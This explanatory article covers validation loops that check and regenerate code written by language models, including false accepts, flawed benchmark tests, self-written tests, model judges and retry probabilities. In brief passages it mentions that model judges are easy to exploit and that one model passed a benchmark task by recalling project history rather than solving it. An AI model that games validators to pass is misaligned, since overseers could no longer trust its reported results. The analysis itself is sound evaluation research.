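# Output-validation loops for code-writing language models: how tool results are checked, code is regenerated, and the check fails or is gamed

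## What happens in an output-validation loop?

An output-validation loop is a method for getting working code from a large language model. A program prompts the model for code, runs the code, and checks the result against a requirement. If the result meets the requirement, the program returns the code and the loop ends. If not, the program changes the prompt, most often by adding what went wrong, and the model writes the code again.

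Developers use such loops because a model's first attempt may be wrong. The code can look right but crash, or run without errors but return a wrong answer. Chen, Lin and colleagues note in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023) that generated programs can fail even tests included in the prompt. A computer can run code within seconds and record what happens, an advantage code has over most of what a language model writes. Without a loop, people test the code, reword the prompt to reflect what they found, and generate again by hand. Levin, Gwilt and colleagues describe this routine as tedious and error-prone in *Effective LLM-Driven Code Generation with Pythoness* (2025).

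### The parts of the loop

The *generator* is the language model that writes the code. The code runs in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment such as a virtual machine with no access to the developer's files or passwords. Isolation matters because nothing has vetted the code before it runs. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), which describes one of the first such loops, strongly advises isolation for this reason. Not all published examples do this. LangChain's *Code generation with RAG and self-correction*, a tutorial for a popular framework for language-model programs, passes the generated code to Python's `exec` function, which runs it in the same process as the loop. A sandbox usually has a time limit too. Google Cloud's *Execute code with the Gemini API* gives a maximum of 30 seconds per run for code written by Google's Gemini models, so a program that would never finish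 is stopped.

The sandbox returns the *tool output*, such as printed text, errors, test results, files or figures. The *validator* checks this output against a *threshold*, the score or condition that the output must meet. A validator can be as simple as a check that the code ran without an error, or it can be a compiler, a test suite, a written rule or a second language model. For a test suite, the threshold is usually that all the tests pass.

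When the output fails the check, the *revision step* prepares the next prompt. It can reuse the original prompt unchanged, add the failed code and the evidence of failure, or rewrite the task description. The *retry budget* limits the rounds, time, money or tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure and bill text) that the loop can use. A round here means one pass through the loop after the first attempt, so a budget of two rounds allows three attempts.

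```
prompt = task
for round in 0, 1, ..., retry_budget:     # round 0 is the first attempt
    code   = generate(prompt)             # generator
    output = run_in_sandbox(code)         # tool output
    score  = validate(task, output)       # validator
    if score >= threshold:
        return code, accepted = True
    prompt = revise(task, code, output)   # revision step
return code, accepted = False             # budget exhausted
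```

Developers can easily leave out the flag that shows whether the returned code passed its check. Without it, the loop's caller cannot tell whether the code passed or was only the last attempt.

### One task, start to finish

As an invented but typical example, suppose a model must write a Python function `median(values)` that returns the median of a non-empty list of numbers. The validator consists of two tests, and the code must pass both.

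```python
def test_odd():
    assert median([7, 1, 5]) == 5

def test_even():
    assert median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 2.5
```

The model's first attempt sorts the list and takes the element in the middle:

```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

This code runs without an error, and for a list of odd length it is right. A list of even length has no middle element, and the median is then the average of the two nearest the middle. The sandbox runs the tests, and the tool output, slightly shortened, is:

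```
>       assert median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 2.5
E       assert 3 == 2.5
E        +  where 3 = median([4, 1, 3, 2])
1 failed, 1 passed
```

One test out of two is below the threshold. The revision step builds a new prompt from the task, the failed code and the message:

```
Write a Python function median(values) that returns the median
of a non-empty list of numbers.

This earlier version is wrong:

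    def median(values):
        ordered = sorted(values)
        return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]

It fails a test. median([4, 1, 3, 2]) should return 2.5,
but it returned 3. Return a corrected function.
```

The message supplies an input, the value the function returned and the value it should have returned, which narrows the search for the fault a good deal. The second attempt handles the two cases separately:

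```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    mid = len(ordered) // 2
    if len(ordered) % 2 == 1:
        return ordered[mid]
    return (ordered[mid - 1] + ordered[mid]) / 2
```

Both tests pass, the score reaches the threshold, and the loop returns this version after one round. Many of the programs that loops repair start out nearly correct, as this one did. In two of Chen and colleagues' experiments, between 60% and 70% of the successful fixes corrected a program that ran but gave the wrong output, typically one already very close to a correct solution. The rest corrected crashes.

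### Where the loops came from

Three papers from the spring of 2023 set the pattern for this design. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single model write a draft, criticise it and then revise it, with all earlier drafts and criticisms kept in the prompt. Their method does not require running the code. The feedback on a slow program, for example, might be that a formula could replace the loop. Shinn and colleagues split the work among an actor that writes, an evaluator that scores and a third component that turns each failure into a short written lesson for the next attempt. For programming tasks, their evaluator ran up to six unit tests that the model had written itself. A unit test checks one small piece of a program against a known answer, as in the median example. Self-Debug, by Chen and colleagues, is closest to the pseudocode above. It runs the program, feeds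 the test results back to the model, and can also ask the model to explain its code line by line. Their database query tasks had no tests, so the model explained its own query, compared the explanation with the question and judged whether the query was right.

Pythoness, the 2025 system of Levin and colleagues, builds the loop into the programming language. The developer writes an empty function and attaches a description and a set of tests. The first time the program calls that function, Pythoness uses a model to generate the body, compiles it, checks the type of value it returns and runs the tests. It keeps trying to repair the code until the tests pass or it reaches the limit on tries, and it stores code that passes for later use. If the description changes, it starts again. The models used in the 2023 experiments, among them Codex, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are long out of date, so their scores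 are poor evidence of what a loop achieves now, but the control flow has dated much less.

### How a loop ends

An output-validation loop ends when it accepts some code or exhausts its budget. The validator has only indirect evidence of whether the code is correct, so it can accept incorrect code or reject correct code.

The loop in the median example ended by accepting correct code, but without `test_even` it would have accepted the first attempt, which is wrong for every list of even length whose two middle values differ. Accepting incorrect code is called a *false accept*. Levin and colleagues show one on a problem from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The task was to find the longest pair of adjacent, equally long stretches of rising numbers in a list. Given a description and no tests, Pythoness checked only that the code compiled and ran. It accepted the first attempt, which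 passed only 469 of the site's 1,111 private tests. Given nine tests as well, Pythoness refined its code twice, and the final version passed all 1,111. This comparison covers only one problem, and it doesn't isolate the effect of checking, because the tests were also in the prompt and gave the model more information about the task.

Tests that a model writes for itself can pass incorrect programs. Shinn and colleagues found that, among GPT-4's programs that passed such tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, a similar set. A model's opinion of its own work, without tests, can be even less reliable. In the mathematics task of Madaan and colleagues, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good in 94% of cases, although it had solved only about 75% of the problems.

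A *false reject* occurs when correct code fails the check. In the median example, the corrected function would fail a third test, `median([0.1, 0.2]) == 0.15`, because computers store such fractions inexactly and the function returns 0.15000000000000002. The test is wrong, but the loop will still ask for a repair. Tests written by the model itself produce many false rejects. In experiments by Shinn and colleagues, 40% of the programs that failed such tests on HumanEval, and 59% on MBPP, were correct. Shinn and colleagues consider false rejects less harmful than false accepts, because the model may spot the bad test and keep its code, whereas a false accept ends the loop at once. Their reasoning holds only if the model leaves correct code unchanged in the next round.

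Finally, the loop can run out of budget. LangChain sets `max_iterations = 3`, and its tutorial shows a run that uses all three. The first two programs fail while importing libraries, and the third imports its libraries but then crashes. The loop still returns the third program. The same condition ends the loop whether there is no error or the limit has been reached, so the only record of the failure is an error flag in the stored state, which the caller has to check. Pythoness reports a failure instead. Self-Refine returns the last draft, whatever the reason for stopping. An exhausted budget can also hide a false reject, where the final program is right and the test is wrong.

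Stated limits tend to be low, and they apply to different things. LangChain's limit of three attempts includes the first, so it allows two retries. Madaan and colleagues stopped after at most four iterations of feedback and revision. Chen and colleagues allowed ten debugging turns but found that most successful runs ended within three. Google Cloud's 30-second limit applies to a single run of the code, not to the number of tries.

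### Who decides whether to run the code

In all of these systems, ordinary software, now called the *harness*, surrounds the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as the code that wraps around a model and controls how it is called. The harness builds prompts, calls tools, keeps track of state and runs the loop. Harnesses differ in whether the check is compulsory, which the pseudocode doesn't show.

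In both LangChain's tutorial and Pythoness, the model can't skip the check or end the loop on its own. The tutorial's program is a graph of steps, and the only path out of the generation step leads to the checking step. Pythoness runs the tests every time it generates a function.

Other tools leave the decision to the model. Google's *Code execution*, the developer documentation for this Gemini feature, describes a model that writes and runs Python and learns from the results until it reaches a final output. Google Cloud's page adds that the model decides when to use the tool. In the documentation's example, a user asks for the sum of the first 50 prime numbers. The model writes a program, the sandbox returns the list of primes and their total, 5117, and the model reports the total. No separate validator counts the primes, though the prompt includes an instruction to make sure the model gets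 all 50.

Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, has some data on how often models test their work when nothing compels them to. A coding agent is a language model in a harness that lets it write, run and revise code over many turns. Canedo gave six models the same job, a task-management service in the programming language TypeScript with seven components and 25 web addresses to serve. The harness offered five tools: write a file, read a file, list the files, run a command, and declare the work done. Each model made 15 attempts of up to 50 turns. The study mainly compared ways of writing the specification, but the harness also logged every run of the compiler and of a demo script that exercised the finished service from end to end.

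| Model | Trials in which it ran the demo | Compiler runs per trial | Mean quality score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 5.1 | 8.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 of 15 (80%) | 8.6 | 6.55 |
| GPT-5 | 8 of 15 (53%) | 4.1 | 7.08 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6 of 15 (40%) | 4.7 | 6.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 15 (20%) | 3.7 | 6.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 15 (0%) | 2.1 | 6.35 |

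Given the same tools, Sonnet 4.6 ran its demo every time and Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. Every model used the compiler, which checks that code is well formed, but code that compiles can still fail as soon as it runs.

The quality scores only loosely support Canedo's reading of the demo rate as a proxy for capability that falls steadily from the strongest model to the weakest. Haiku ran its demo more often than GPT-5 but scored lower, and Gemini Flash never ran it but scored slightly above Gemini Pro. The steady fall comes partly from sorting the models by demo rate. The scores also come from a model judge, Sonnet 4.6, although a check with GPT-5 as a second judge found no sign that either model favoured its own family's code. The experiment doesn't show that running the demo improved the code, because each model could choose whether to run it.

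The percentages are uncertain because each model had only 15 trials, all on one software system. A result of 8 out of 15 is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 27% to 79%. The models are also not the newest (Google's documentation already uses Gemini 3.8 Flash in its examples), and newer ones may well test more. Still, the gap between always testing and never testing is too wide for chance to explain, and it shows that access to a sandbox does not by itself produce a loop.

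A model that controls the loop also decides when to stop, and Canedo found that models stopped both too early and too late. Gemini Flash quit early, after 12.5 turns on average. Haiku and GPT-5-mini could fall into what Canedo calls a compilation death spiral, in which fixing one error introduces another and the turns run out without progress. When given a detailed specification, Sonnet sometimes kept rewriting code that already compiled, for 38 turns or more and over a million tokens. If an agent has not run its own tests, Canedo advises checking its code externally before trusting it.

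## What can the check see, and what does a pass prove?

A validator checks for a property that correct code has, such as compiling or returning 5 for a certain list, and a pass proves only that the code has that property. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) attributes part of the difficulty of proving more to Rice's theorem (1953), under which no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property.

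Checks differ in how many wrong programs they exclude and in how far a failure can be trusted. Nearly all correct programs compile, so a compiler error is close to conclusive evidence that a program is wrong, but a clean compile is weak evidence that it is correct. A test with an expected answer excludes far more wrong programs, but it will reject correct ones if that answer is wrong.

### Compiling, running and looking right

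The weakest check is that the code parses or compiles. This version of the earlier `median` function passes it in Python:

```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return orderd[len(ordered) // 2]
```

The last line misspells `ordered`. Python looks up names only when it runs a line, so the function compiles and then crashes on its first call. Compilers for stricter languages catch misspelled names and mismatched types. They still can't check whether a function returns the median, so the faulty first attempt in the median example would compile in any language.

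Running the code catches the misspelling. A crash is good evidence of a fault, though the fault may lie in the sandbox, which can lack a library or cut off a slow but correct program. A clean run is much weaker evidence, above all in data analysis, where the result is a number that nobody knows in advance. Suppose the task is to report the mean delivery time from a file of eight orders, and the model writes this script:

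```python
import csv

with open("deliveries.csv") as f:
    minutes = [float(row["minutes"]) for row in csv.DictReader(f)]

print("Mean delivery time:", round(sum(minutes) / len(minutes), 1), "minutes")
```

The times in the file are 42, 38, 0, 45, 35, 0, 40 and 40, and the script prints a mean of 30.0 minutes. The two zeros are cancelled orders. Without them the mean is 40.0, so the script understates the delivery time by a quarter. The script raises no error, and 30 minutes is believable.

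Checking the form of the output doesn't catch this mistake. A loop might require a field named `mean_minutes` that holds a number between 1 and 180, but both 30.0 and 40.0 meet that requirement. Pythoness's check on the type of a returned value has the same limit. To catch the mistake, the validator needs a fact that is in neither the code nor the output, namely that a zero in this file means a cancelled order.

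### StarCodex: four layers and a performance gate

Developers often combine several quick checks. *StarCodex* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop for analysing measurements of Starlink, the satellite internet service. When new measurements arrive, the system looks for missing analyses and has OpenAI's coding agent Codex write a script for each. Every script must pass four layers of validation. The table shows how each layer would apply to the delivery script if a similar system were checking it.

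| Layer | What StarCodex requires | The delivery script |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The program exists, compiles, runs and is not a placeholder | Passes |
| Data | It declares and respects the expected input and output formats | Passes if it reads the right column and writes the right field |
| Measurement | The result is tied to real Starlink measurements or to failures seen when replaying them | Passes, because the number comes from the real file |
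| Output | The expected report, table, figure or list exists and is not empty | Passes |

The wrong mean could therefore pass all four layers. The measurement layer is the most unusual because it guards against a script that produces a tidy figure from invented data, but a script that mishandles real data can still pass it. When a script fails, StarCodex records which layer it failed, the reason (such as a missing output file) and the correction needed, and adds this to the next prompt. Requiring every layer to pass can only reduce false accepts, but false rejects accumulate because any one layer can reject a correct script.

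In their experiments, Luo and colleagues added a separate performance gate. One task was to rank segments of satellite data with the risky ones first. The system scored each new script on recordings not used to write or repair it, and compared it with the best stored script. In one case, the stored script had an average precision of 0.501 (on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean true cases rank nearer the top) and found six risky segments within its review budget. Codex's first script ran but scored 0.490 and found five, so the gate rejected it. After a repair, it scored 0.518 and found six, and the gate accepted it.

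This gate checks whether the script does its job, which none of the four layers does. However, it needs data with known answers, and in this case the results of the rejected and accepted scripts differ by only one segment. The effect of the four layers is unknown because Luo and colleagues tested the system without repair and without some other steps, but never with a layer removed.

### Tests with known answers

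The blind spot of an example test is every input that it doesn't include. This function passes both tests from the median example:

```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(set(values))
    mid = len(ordered) // 2
    if len(ordered) % 2 == 1:
        return ordered[mid]
    return (ordered[mid - 1] + ordered[mid]) / 2
```

Converting the list to a set removes duplicates. Neither test list contains any, so the function returns the expected 5 and 2.5. For the list 1, 1, 5, it returns 3.0, but the correct median is 1.

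Thin test suites let many incorrect programs through. In 2023 the EvalPlus project extended HumanEval to 80 times as many tests and MBPP to 35 times as many. An earlier version of *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on both the original and extended tests. GPT-4o passed 91.5% of the MBPP problems on the original tests but 76.5% on the extended ones, so about one in six of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. On HumanEval its score fell from 92.1% to 87.8%, or about one passing program in twenty. Thorough test suites are comparatively easy to write for exercises this short.

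### When people write the wrong test

Human-written test suites also reject correct code. The best evidence comes from audits of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The model receives a report or request along with the project's code and must write a change. That change must pass all the tests from the project developers' own change, as well as older tests that should still pass. The model never sees any of these tests.

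OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every flaw they flagged. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the audited problems. OpenAI chose problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and these are more likely to be flawed, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if all the other problems were sound, about 16% of the 500 would be flawed.

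The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that enforced a detail of the original developers' solution. In one example, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A solution without a function of that name fails before any test runs, even if it solves the described problem. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One description covers a single missing feature of a mathematical function, but the developers' change addressed three separate issues, and the tests check all three.

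The two flaws would have different effects in a loop that used these suites as its validator. The import error names the missing function, so a model that saw the message could add it in the next round, with little harm. A test for unrequested behaviour would push the model to change things nobody asked it to change.

Flawed tests also make a pass harder to interpret. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not call for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that a release of the software had added this parameter. The model passed by using project history from its training data, so the pass is poor evidence that it could have solved the problem from the description.

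OpenAI advised other developers to move to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the advice after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the benchmark's 731 public tasks, of which an automated filter flagged 286 for closer review. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the 731. Software engineers, five to a task, classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. The counts leave out any broken tasks that the filter missed.

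This second audit also looked for tests that were too lenient. The engineers named low coverage, which lets an incomplete fix pass, as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark; the figure from the agent review was 4.1%. Lenient tests are harder to notice than strict ones because nobody has a reason to investigate a program that passes. OpenAI has a stake in the results, since these benchmarks score its own models, but the flaws in its published examples are easy to see. The tests came from working projects, where developers write them to confirm one change, not to judge every possible solution. Many teams that build a loop around an existing codebase will start with tests like these.

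### Tests that the model writes itself

Where no tests exist, the loop can ask the model to write them. The model then has to work out the right answers from the task description, and a misreading can spoil the tests, the program or both. Chen, Tao and colleagues give an example from HumanEval. The function `circular_shift` takes a number and moves its digits a given number of places to the right, wrapping round at the end. If the shift is greater than the number of digits, it must return the digits in reverse order. The model's program, slightly condensed and with its variables renamed, is:

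```python
def circular_shift(x, shift):
    digits = str(x)
    if shift >= len(digits):
        return digits[::-1]
    return digits[-shift:] + digits[:-shift]
```

One of the model's own tests expects `circular_shift(12345, 6)` to return 51234, which contradicts the rule about reversal. The program correctly returns 54321, so it fails the test.

The program does contain a different mistake. It uses `>=` where it should use `>`. Shifting five digits by five places returns them to their original order, so a shift of 5 should return 12345, but the program returns 54321. The program passes the other two tests shown in the example, which use shifts of 0 and 2, so if someone deleted the bad test, the wrong program would pass both remaining tests.

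Chen, Tao and colleagues measured how common such errors are. They had four models write a program and ten tests for each problem, then checked the tests against reference solutions. On HumanEval and MBPP, 77% to 90% of the expected outputs were right, varying by model and benchmark. But only 44% to 59% of the test suites had no wrong outputs, and one wrong output is enough to reject a correct program. The models were better at choosing test inputs, and 91% to 98% of those were valid.

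Their paper also compares the self-written tests' verdict on each program with the true verdict. The rates in the next table are calculated from the percentages they report. LiveCodeBench is a set of harder problems from programming competitions.

| Model | HumanEval: correct programs rejected | HumanEval: wrong programs accepted | LiveCodeBench: correct programs rejected | LiveCodeBench: wrong programs accepted |
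|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 20% | 70% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42% | 22% | 72% | 2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 50% | 12% | 81% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 56% | 24% | 84% | 2% |

The acceptance rates for HumanEval rest on few cases, because the models got most of its 164 problems right. GPT-4o's 20% is about 4 programs out of 20. On MBPP, the tests accepted between 19% and 33% of the wrong programs. The rejection rates are more reliable, and they are very high. Of GPT-4o's HumanEval programs that failed their tests, 77% were correct, compared with 40% for GPT-4 in the experiments of Shinn and colleagues. Part of the difference probably comes from the number of tests (ten for GPT-4o, at most six for GPT-4), since each extra test could contain a wrong answer.

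On the hard LiveCodeBench problems, each of the four models produced between one and three programs that passed their own tests, and all of these programs were wrong. A pass on these problems was therefore no evidence of correctness. The low acceptance rates for LiveCodeBench as a whole look more reassuring because they combine problems of all difficulties. The next section calculates how the balance of right and wrong programs changes the meaning of a pass.

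### How wrong tests mislead a repair

A wrong test does further damage when the loop adds its details to the next prompt. For example, the model may be told that `circular_shift(12345, 6)` should return 51234 and that its program returned something else. Either the program or the test could be wrong, and if the model changes the program to match the test, it breaks the part that worked.

Chen, Tao and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback. The first was only a statement that the program was wrong. The second added the failed test, with the expected and actual output. The third was a trace of the program's execution on the test input, without the verdict or the expected output. They split the program into blocks that run from start to finish without branching and recorded the value of every variable before and after each block. For `circular_shift`, for example, the trace shows that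 the program has counted five digits by the end of the first block. Because the trace records only what the program did, a wrong expected output from the model can't affect the repair.

The table gives the percentage of HumanEval problems solved on the extended tests, first without repair and then after two rounds of repair. The last column, from the earlier version of the paper, shows the results of repair with the benchmark's own tests instead of the model's.

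| Model | First attempt | Own tests, verdict only | Own tests, full details | Execution trace | Benchmark's tests, full details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 86.6 | 85.4 | 88.4 | 92.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 86.6 | 79.3 | 87.2 | 94.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 69.5 | 67.1 | 74.4 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 82.3 | 84.1 |

All four models did worse when they revised their code using their own tests than when they stopped at the first attempt, and the fuller feedback did the most harm. Claude lost nearly ten points. The same level of detail helped every model when the feedback came from the benchmark's tests, so the harm came from the models' own tests rather than the detail itself.

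Chen, Tao and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that execution traces consistently outperform verdicts from self-written tests. One problem in HumanEval accounts for 0.6 points, so the gains of GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen in the trace column are one problem each, from a single run. Claude still lost three problems with the trace. Here the trace helps mostly by avoiding harm. Its gains on LiveCodeBench after two rounds were also small, between 0.5 and 1.6 points. GPT-4o did better there with the bare verdict, which raised its score from 46.0% to 49.1%, compared with 47.6% with the trace. On harder problems most first attempts are wrong, so a verdict that the program is wrong is usually true even when the test behind it is faulty.

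All four models date from 2024. Current models very probably write fewer wrong tests, so the measured rates may not apply to them. But a loop that requires a program to pass every test the model wrote will still reject a correct program if just one test in ten expects the wrong answer.

### Asking a model for the verdict

A model judge reads the task, the code and usually the output, and decides whether to accept. It can consider requirements that no test covers, such as whether the code answers the user's question. The Qwen Team see a trade-off between validators: unit tests are cheap and fairly hard to fool, but cover only a small part of what the user wants; model judges are cheap and cover more, but are easier to exploit; human experts do well on both coverage and resistance to exploitation, but cost too much to use at scale. Later sections cover exploitation, but even without it, a judge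 can't find an error that its evidence doesn't show. A judge that reads the delivery script and its output, but not the data file, can't discover that the zeros are cancelled orders.

Judges that can run commands have more evidence to use. The Qwen Team built one to screen programming tasks for use in training. It explores the project's files, reads the tests and decides, among other things, whether the tests match the task description. Measured against human labels, its best configuration had 76% precision and 87% recall. If a match counts as the positive verdict, as the name of the measure suggests, about a quarter of the tasks it approved had tests that people considered mismatched, and it missed 13% of the tasks with well-matched tests. To reach these figures, it needed the correct solution, which a loop doesn't have. With worked examples but no solution, precision and recall were both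 79%.

These numbers measure how well a model judges tests, so they can't be used as its false-accept and false-reject rates for programs. They do show that the judge did much worse on this question than on whether the task description was clear, where its precision was 100% in the same two configurations. A judge of programs also has to compare a description with the behaviour of code.

### TriVAL: three gates and a rule for assigning blame

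*TriVAL* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places model judges at three points in a process that turns a written planning problem, such as how much stock to buy each month, into equations and then into code for a solver. A solver is a program that finds the best solution to such equations. A misreading at the start can lead to code that runs perfectly but solves the wrong problem, so TriVAL checks each stage before the next one begins.

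| Gate | What the judge examines | Where rejected work goes |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Whether the extracted facts, and the reading chosen for each ambiguous phrase, fit the problem text | Back to the specification |
| Formulation | Whether the variables, constraints and objective express the problem correctly | A local correction, or a new formulation from the same specification |
| Code | Whether the code and the solver's result agree with the formulation | The code if it departs from the formulation, otherwise the formulation |

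Before the third gate, an ordinary repair loop runs the code and fixes crashes, for up to 20 rounds. The judge then attributes the fault to the code if it differs from the equations, and to the equations if the code matches them but the result is still abnormal. Fang and colleagues give the example of a formulation that applied a storage limit to the stock at the end of the month instead of just after a purchase. The code implemented the equations faithfully, and the solver reported that no solution existed. That message alone isn't enough to identify which stage went wrong, and a loop that could only rewrite the code would have tried to repair code that already matched the equations.

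The rule has a gap because the third gate can't send work back to the specification. If the first gate accepts a misreading, later gates can revise the equations but not the specification. Each gate also runs for at most five rounds, then passes on the current version even if the judge never accepted it. TriVAL returns the same three items either way, without flagging whether the judge accepted them.

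The judges nevertheless clearly increased the number of problems solved. Fang and colleagues tested TriVAL with the model DeepSeek-V3.2 on NL4COP, their own set of 150 difficult planning problems. TriVAL solved 87.3% in the best of five runs, compared with 69.3% in the best run without any of its three judges. Removing only the formulation judge lowered the best-run score by 11.3 points, compared with 3.3 for the code judge and 1.3 for the specification judge. The versions without judges still had the loop that repairs crashes, but running the code often doesn't expose errors in the variables or constraints, which made up 24 of the 26 additional failures without any judges. The judges raised token use by about half, from 41,600 to 62,800.

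The headline scores are flattering because they come from the best of five runs, but a second experiment reports averages. Fang and colleagues added the formulation and code judges to another system, OR-LLM-Agent, and its mean score on NL4COP rose from 52.0% to 70.2%. Almost 30% of the answers were still wrong after both judges had examined them. Some of these will have moved on without approval because they reached the round limit, and the paper doesn't separate them from the ones a judge approved, so the judges' false-accept rate is unknown.

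The scores also depend on a partial check. Fang and colleagues explain that no general automatic test can establish whether two formulations are equivalent. The benchmark counts a program as correct if its final value, such as the lowest total cost, matches the reference to within about one part in a million. A program that omits a constraint therefore counts as correct if that constraint does not affect the best value.

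## What does a threshold do to errors when the loop keeps retrying?

Each time the check rejects a program, the loop gives the model another chance to write a wrong program that passes. If the check accepts one wrong program in ten, the share of tasks that end in a false accept can therefore be several times higher than 10%.

The effect is easiest to calculate for resampling, where every attempt starts from the original instruction, and it is simplest to assume that the attempts are independent. Let *p* be the probability that an attempt is correct. The check accepts a correct program with probability *s* and a wrong one with probability *f*, so *f* is the false-accept rate and 1 − *s* is the false-reject rate. The probability that a single attempt passes is then:

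```
a = p·s + (1 − p)·f
```

For the loop to deliver wrong code on the third attempt, say, the check must reject the first two attempts, with probability (1 − a)², and then accept a wrong third one, with probability (1 − p)f. Adding up these probabilities for every attempt from the first to the *k*th gives the first line below, and the same steps give the other two:

```
P(wrong code within k attempts) = (1 − p)·f / a  ×  [1 − (1 − a)^k]
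P(right code within k attempts) =       p·s / a  ×  [1 − (1 − a)^k]
P(nothing accepted)             = (1 − a)^k
```

The next table applies these formulas to two tasks, with a check that accepts 95% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones. The model gets the easier task right in 30% of attempts and the harder task in 2%.

| Task | Attempts | Right code delivered | Wrong code delivered | Nothing accepted |
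|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier (p = 0.3) | 1 | 28.5% | 7.0% | 64.5% |
| Easier | 5 | 71% | 17.5% | 11% |
| Easier | 20 | 80% | 20% | under 0.1% |
| Harder (p = 0.02) | 1 | 1.9% | 9.8% | 88% |
| Harder | 5 | 7.5% | 39% | 54% |
| Harder | 20 | 15% | 77% | 8% |

On the easier tasks, four retries raise the share of tasks with accepted correct code by about 43 percentage points and the share with accepted wrong code by about 10. On the harder tasks, they mostly replace visible failures with wrong code that the loop accepts. After twenty attempts, the loop has accepted a program for 92% of the harder tasks, and five out of six of those programs are wrong.

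For a single task, the retry budget changes how much code the loop delivers but not what share of it is right. Each attempt adds right and wrong code in the same ratio:

```
right : wrong  =  p / (1 − p)  ×  s / f
```

About 80% of the accepted code is right on the easier task and 16% on the harder one, however many attempts the loop makes. A false-accept rate therefore has to be compared with the success rate. A false-accept rate of 10% is a third of a 30% success rate but five times a 2% success rate. On the harder task, *f* would have to fall to about 2% for half of the accepted programs to be right.

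### The tasks that remain

A loop in practice receives a mixture of tasks, usually with no way to identify the hard ones in advance. Suppose half are like the easier task above and half are like the harder one. Code for the easier tasks tends to pass early, so hard tasks make up a growing share of those still in the loop.

| Attempt | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks as a share of those still in the loop | 50% | 65% | 78% | 94% |
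| Share of the code accepted on this attempt that is right | 64% | 56% | 46% | 26% |

The check is equally strict on every attempt, but a pass on the tenth is weaker evidence that the code is correct than a pass on the first, because a task that takes ten attempts is probably hard. A loop that reports only "accepted" discards useful information when it could easily report the number of attempts too.

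Variation in difficulty also reduces the benefit of retrying. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from mathematics in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27% per attempt. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The measured success rates imply only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

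The same sorting seems to occur in *AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026), which describes a loop that revises a written specification until a coding agent can rebuild a program from it. Of 31 tasks that failed at the start, 19 reached the second round of revision and 11 the third. The share of rebuilt programs that passed their tests fell from 60% in the first round to 56% in the second and 45% in the third. The samples are small, but sorting by difficulty would produce this pattern.

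Some of the remaining tasks may be impossible rather than hard. In *The Verification Horizon*, badly specified tasks made up a much larger share of the tasks a model never solved than of those it often solved. If a faulty test rejects every correct program, *s* is zero for that task, and any code the loop eventually accepts is wrong.

Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, examines what this means when many tasks share one budget of attempts. If the check is perfect and each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that the first success comes after *k* failures is p(1 − p)^k. The fifth attempt adds 7 percentage points to the chance of solving a task when *p* is 30%. It adds under 2 points when *p* is 2%, and almost nothing when *p* is 90%, because earlier attempts have nearly always solved the task. Extra attempts help most on tasks of middling difficulty, but Bae found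 at least 13 published methods that give the most attempts to the hardest tasks.

Bae also tested methods that use the results so far to choose which unsolved task to try next. Each failure lowers a task's estimated chance of success, so attempts shift towards more promising tasks. On the hardest set of tasks, one such method raised the share solved from 14% to 27%, with an average of 16 attempts per task. It needed a related model's past results on the same tasks as a starting estimate, and without them no method Bae tried beat taking the unsolved tasks in turn. The gain also nearly disappeared when the check accepted 5% of wrong answers. The ratio above explains why, since even a 5% false-accept rate can exceed the success rate on tasks the model rarely solves. Most of this evidence comes from replaying stored answers by open models of up to 70 billion parameters, so the size of the effect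 for current leading models is unknown.

### The 2024 case against unlimited resampling

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), first circulated as *Inference Scaling fLaws*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that false accepts limit what a weak model can achieve by generating programs until one passes its tests, however many it generates. At the time, researchers hoped this method would let a weak, cheap model match a strong one. The paper's models are now out of date and it is best read as history, but its argument is clear and later papers still build on it.

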